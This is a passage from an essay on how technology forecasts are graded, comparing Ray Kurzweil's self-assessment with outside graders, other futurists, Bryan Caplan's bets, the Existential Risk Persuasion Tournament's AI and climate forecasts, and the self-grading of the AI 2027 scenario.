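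In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu graded 59 of Kurzweil's predictions from a list on Wikipedia and found four correct. He chose that list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it as proof that Kurzweil's predictions were 86% accurate.

| Grader | Predictions for | Number | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
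| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Various years | 59 | 7% | 93% |

The remainder in each row were partly right or impossible to decide.

### Why the graders disagree

The graders disagree on how many predictions there were. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct. Dividing the text into predictions differently changes the result. For example, the book says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads are still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. By that marking, Kurzweil got one of two predictions right if the halves count separately,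 but was wrong if they count as a single prediction.

A second disagreement is about near misses. Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true within a year or two of the date. He defends this with a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil argues that his picture of the future would still be the right one, since his critics think such a machine is centuries away or impossible.

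That is a fair reply to a critic who said "never", but it is little help to someone who wants to know when. Kurzweil says in the same essay that he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, so by his own account the dates are the valuable part of his forecasts.

A forecast's score also depends on how the scorer interprets ordinary words. Kurzweil gave himself credit for two predictions by interpreting them in ways that most readers in 1999 would not have. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because of music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this "essentially correct" after counting the devices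 in a person's pockets and on their desk, which came close to a dozen. He added that the number would soon pass twelve, because he counted each core of a processor as a computer.

Kurzweil also has a legitimate complaint that one critic listed three of his accurate predictions and five supposedly false ones and ignored the rest. A reader of Armstrong's post added that misunderstandings of his predictions tend to count against him, because a garbled prediction is more likely to be false than true. Graders may also not know how widespread a new technology already is, and Kurzweil may overestimate it.

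Luu also objects to Armstrong's method. The percentages count ratings rather than predictions, and volunteers could skip statements, so Luu considers the totals meaningless. This seems too harsh for 2019, when 24 of the 34 volunteers rated all 105 statements. The objection is stronger for 2009, when the 172 statements received only about three ratings each. Luu instead averages the ratings for each statement, which for 2019 makes only three "true" and 32 "false", with the other 70 in between. But an average close to "true" or "false" requires near-unanimity, so this measure reduces the number of both clear hits and clear misses.

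### What the misses have in common

Consistent graders can differ in strictness, so no single figure is Kurzweil's true accuracy. All the outside graders scored him far lower than he scored himself. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", noting that 30% is well above chance for claims this specific.

How impressive Kurzweil's record is depends on how hard the predictions were. Luu found that the correct ones on his list were mostly safe, such as the prediction that no economic collapse would end growth. Among the predictions for 2019, the one Armstrong's volunteers most agreed had come true was that a human underclass would still be a problem. The five they unanimously called false all concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls so lifelike that a person could mistake a projection for someone in the room. A proper test would compare Kurzweil with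 other people who judged the same claims in 1999. One of Armstrong's readers remembered marking the predictions he agreed with in the margins of the book when he was in high school, but he wasn't sure he still had it.

Some of the misses were merely early. Another reader pointed out in 2020 that speech recognition and translation apps had become good only in the previous few years, and that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology. If his forecasts for 2009 came true around 2019, he might be about ten years early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. A ten-year delay would move the singularity from 2045 to 2055, while doubling the forty-year wait he announced in 2005 would move it to 2085. Armstrong doubts that the errors are this regular.

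In 2001 Kurzweil wrongly predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. He based this on the claim that it was already adding "almost a half a year every year". According to Luu, the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, 15 years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

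Kurzweil's record shows a consistent lean towards speed, but it doesn't show whether hope of survival causes it. Luu describes the same rounding up in Kurzweil's work on computer chips. Kurzweil plotted the recent fall in transistor size with one much older point from before silicon, and concluded from the resulting curve that the rate of growth was itself increasing. Engineers at the time already expected performance gains to slow, and Luu recalls that undergraduate courses taught this. Someone who thinks every technology improves exponentially would make both this mistake and the previous one without fearing death.

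### Which forecasters did better

Luu graded Kurzweil as part of a wider comparison. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that he couldn't pick only bad ones, and looked for those whose predictions were old enough to check. The best, Patrick Dixon, scored about 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read. Others, such as John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, made predictions too vague to score.

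These writers tended to apply one or two large ideas to every subject and to know little about the subjects themselves. Dixon, for instance, foresaw roughly how fast the price of a telephone line would fall. He concluded that homes would have a great many lines by 2005, even though he expected mobile phones to spread quickly. His prediction was wrong because he hadn't thought about why anyone would want a second line.

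Pessimists seem to have done no better, although Luu checked only a few of them, and only informally. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He changed the dates to the 1970s and 1980s in a later edition, and afterwards denied that he had made predictions.

For contrast, Luu looked at people who knew their fields well. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, made nine predictions about software in 2004, and Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, by Bill Gates and others, correctly described how the web browser would become more important than any operating system. Luu thinks such people succeed because they understand the details and study their own mistakes.

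This may well be right, but his evidence is weak. He chose the accurate forecasters from memory, after he knew how their predictions had turned out, and admits this could bias the comparison. Plenty of experts who were wrong in 2004 never came to his attention. Yegge was also looking five to ten years ahead, while several of the futurists were looking much further. And Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, was wrong despite his expertise when he said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

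Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet against Yudkowsky on the end of the world, has the best record in the comparison. By his own count, he has won all 23 bets that have come due. Most were at even odds, so his record is good evidence that the people who bet against him were overconfident. He also had some luck, because he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

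Caplan wins by betting that nothing dramatic will happen, so his record is less useful for judging a singularity. If he bet against 23 upheavals that each had a 5% chance, he would win every bet about 31% of the time, and if each had a 1% chance, about 79% of the time. A perfect record is therefore only weak evidence of whether the next upheaval has a 1% or a 5% chance.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI

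A forecasting tournament avoids many of these quarrels because the organisers fix the wording and the deadline in advance and ask for probabilities. The largest one on catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate on questions that resolve within about two years, and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

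Nobody can reward a correct forecast about 2100 in time to motivate the forecaster, so the organisers also tried paying people for predicting what other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, despite months of argument and payments for persuading others.

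The experts were not a random sample of their professions. Readers of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So part of the gap between the groups may reflect who wanted to spend four months debating existential risks.

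By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to the progress AI systems actually made.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
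| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than the experts did. If the four results were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', a 65-fold difference. But the results weren't independent, since better language models helped with all four. In the extreme case where they all rise or fall together, they count as one surprise rather than four, and the probability the experts gave the outcome is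 closer to two or three times the superforecasters'.

The experts' lead may not come from knowing more about AI, either. The tournament also asked about green technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, but both times they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which happened to make them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

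Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The trend rule's performance is mildly encouraging for Kurzweil's general approach over two or three years. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur.

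### Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario *AI 2027* against the events of 2025. It concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later put the figure closer to 75%.

When the scenario came out in April 2025, an event it placed at the end of 2027 was 33 months away. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same event would take about 51 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would arrive at the end of 2028. These dates assume that the percentage stays constant, which is doubtful because in the scenario AI increasingly speeds up its own development. If that feedback is weaker than the group thinks, events will fall further behind.

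The grade deserves more trust than Kurzweil's 86%. The group made predictions specific enough to be proven wrong, and it made the embarrassing admission that progress had been slower than predicted. But it chose which measures to include and how to combine them, and "65% of the pace" can still sound like success for a scenario that many people dismissed as fantasy. The grade also covers the least controversial part of the scenario. Many people who rejected *AI 2027* would have accepted that AI systems would keep improving through 2025. They rejected the later part, in which machines take over the research, and a grade for 2025 can't test that.

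Some sceptics also grade their own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who preserved the story of Maes's lost chart, published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight with dates up to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual reviews of them. Because he committed to a fixed day each year, he can't grade himself only when his predictions are doing well. But he still judges his own predictions, and a prediction that something won't happen before a certain year looks correct at every review unless the thing has already happened.

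People who grade their own predictions don't always err in their own favour. Yegge thought Luu's readers had been too generous to him, whereas a futurist Luu mentions gave himself 5 out of 10 when most commenters on a technology forum gave him 0. One remedy is to offer a reward for finding mistakes in the grading, as the consultancy Arb Research did when it graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

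### Sceptics who were wrong

The superforecasters gave a gold-medal performance a 2.3% chance, which is the clearest failed sceptical forecast in the tournament. That forecast alone would have a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Exponential growth bias could explain the error, but so could the sensible habit of expecting little change, which had worked well for them on other questions.

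The underestimates continued in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This counts against the experts' sense of pace, but it doesn't refute their median date of 2050 for AGI, because a person can be wrong about how soon machines will pass a test and right about how long they will take to do most jobs.

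In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Kurzweil had correctly predicted such a victory by 1998, while Hofstadter was wrong about what it would require. Yet Hofstadter's error does not support the enthusiasts' case, because it means that a machine can pass a famous test of intelligence without being very intelligent.

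Critics of AI have graded other people's forecasts and have had their own claims graded. Armstrong and colleagues included Searle and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among the five famous cases they studied, alongside Kurzweil. Dreyfus complained in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the day, not setting a permanent limit, and his words support that reading. Herbert Simon, whom Dreyfus was criticising, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early.

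A grader has to make the same allowance for near misses on both sides. Someone who forgives Kurzweil for predicting a translating telephone several years too early should also forgive a sceptic who expected the mathematics medal in 2030. A grader who counts Ehrlich's famine forecast as a failure because the famine didn't come in the 1970s can't give Kurzweil credit for predicting longer lives by 2011, since they hadn't come by then.

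### From two years to twenty

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about extinction. So far, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk are all close to zero, and none is statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

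A real link could have gone undetected because the participants were all fairly good forecasters and many of the questions overlapped. The next large group of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

Even a long wait won't show very clearly which side estimated the risk of extinction better. If humanity survives until 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction 6% will have a Brier score of 0.0036 on that question, and one who gave it 1% will have 0.0001. A century of good luck could produce that difference. Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction about a million times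 lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters are probably harder to sway, but readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether anyone had checked.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Luu, who quotes him, suggests that technology may be easier to forecast, since someone in 1980 could reasonably have foreseen that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, but not the coincidences that set off the Arab Spring. This is a reason to hope that a trend in AI will hold for longer than five years. It is less helpful for forecasting a singularity, because past trends may no longer be a guide at that point.

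One way to identify good forecasters is to look for people whose earlier twenty-year forecasts were right, though some of them may just have been lucky. *On Futurism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, imagines listening to eighty-year-olds with a good record over three rounds of such forecasts, and predicts that the public would dismiss them as lucky old codgers unless they had status for some other reason. The public might be right to suspect luck. If a thousand people each had a one-in-four chance of guessing right in each round, about 16 would get all three right by chance, and interviewers would still seek out those 16 rather than the people who had been wrong.
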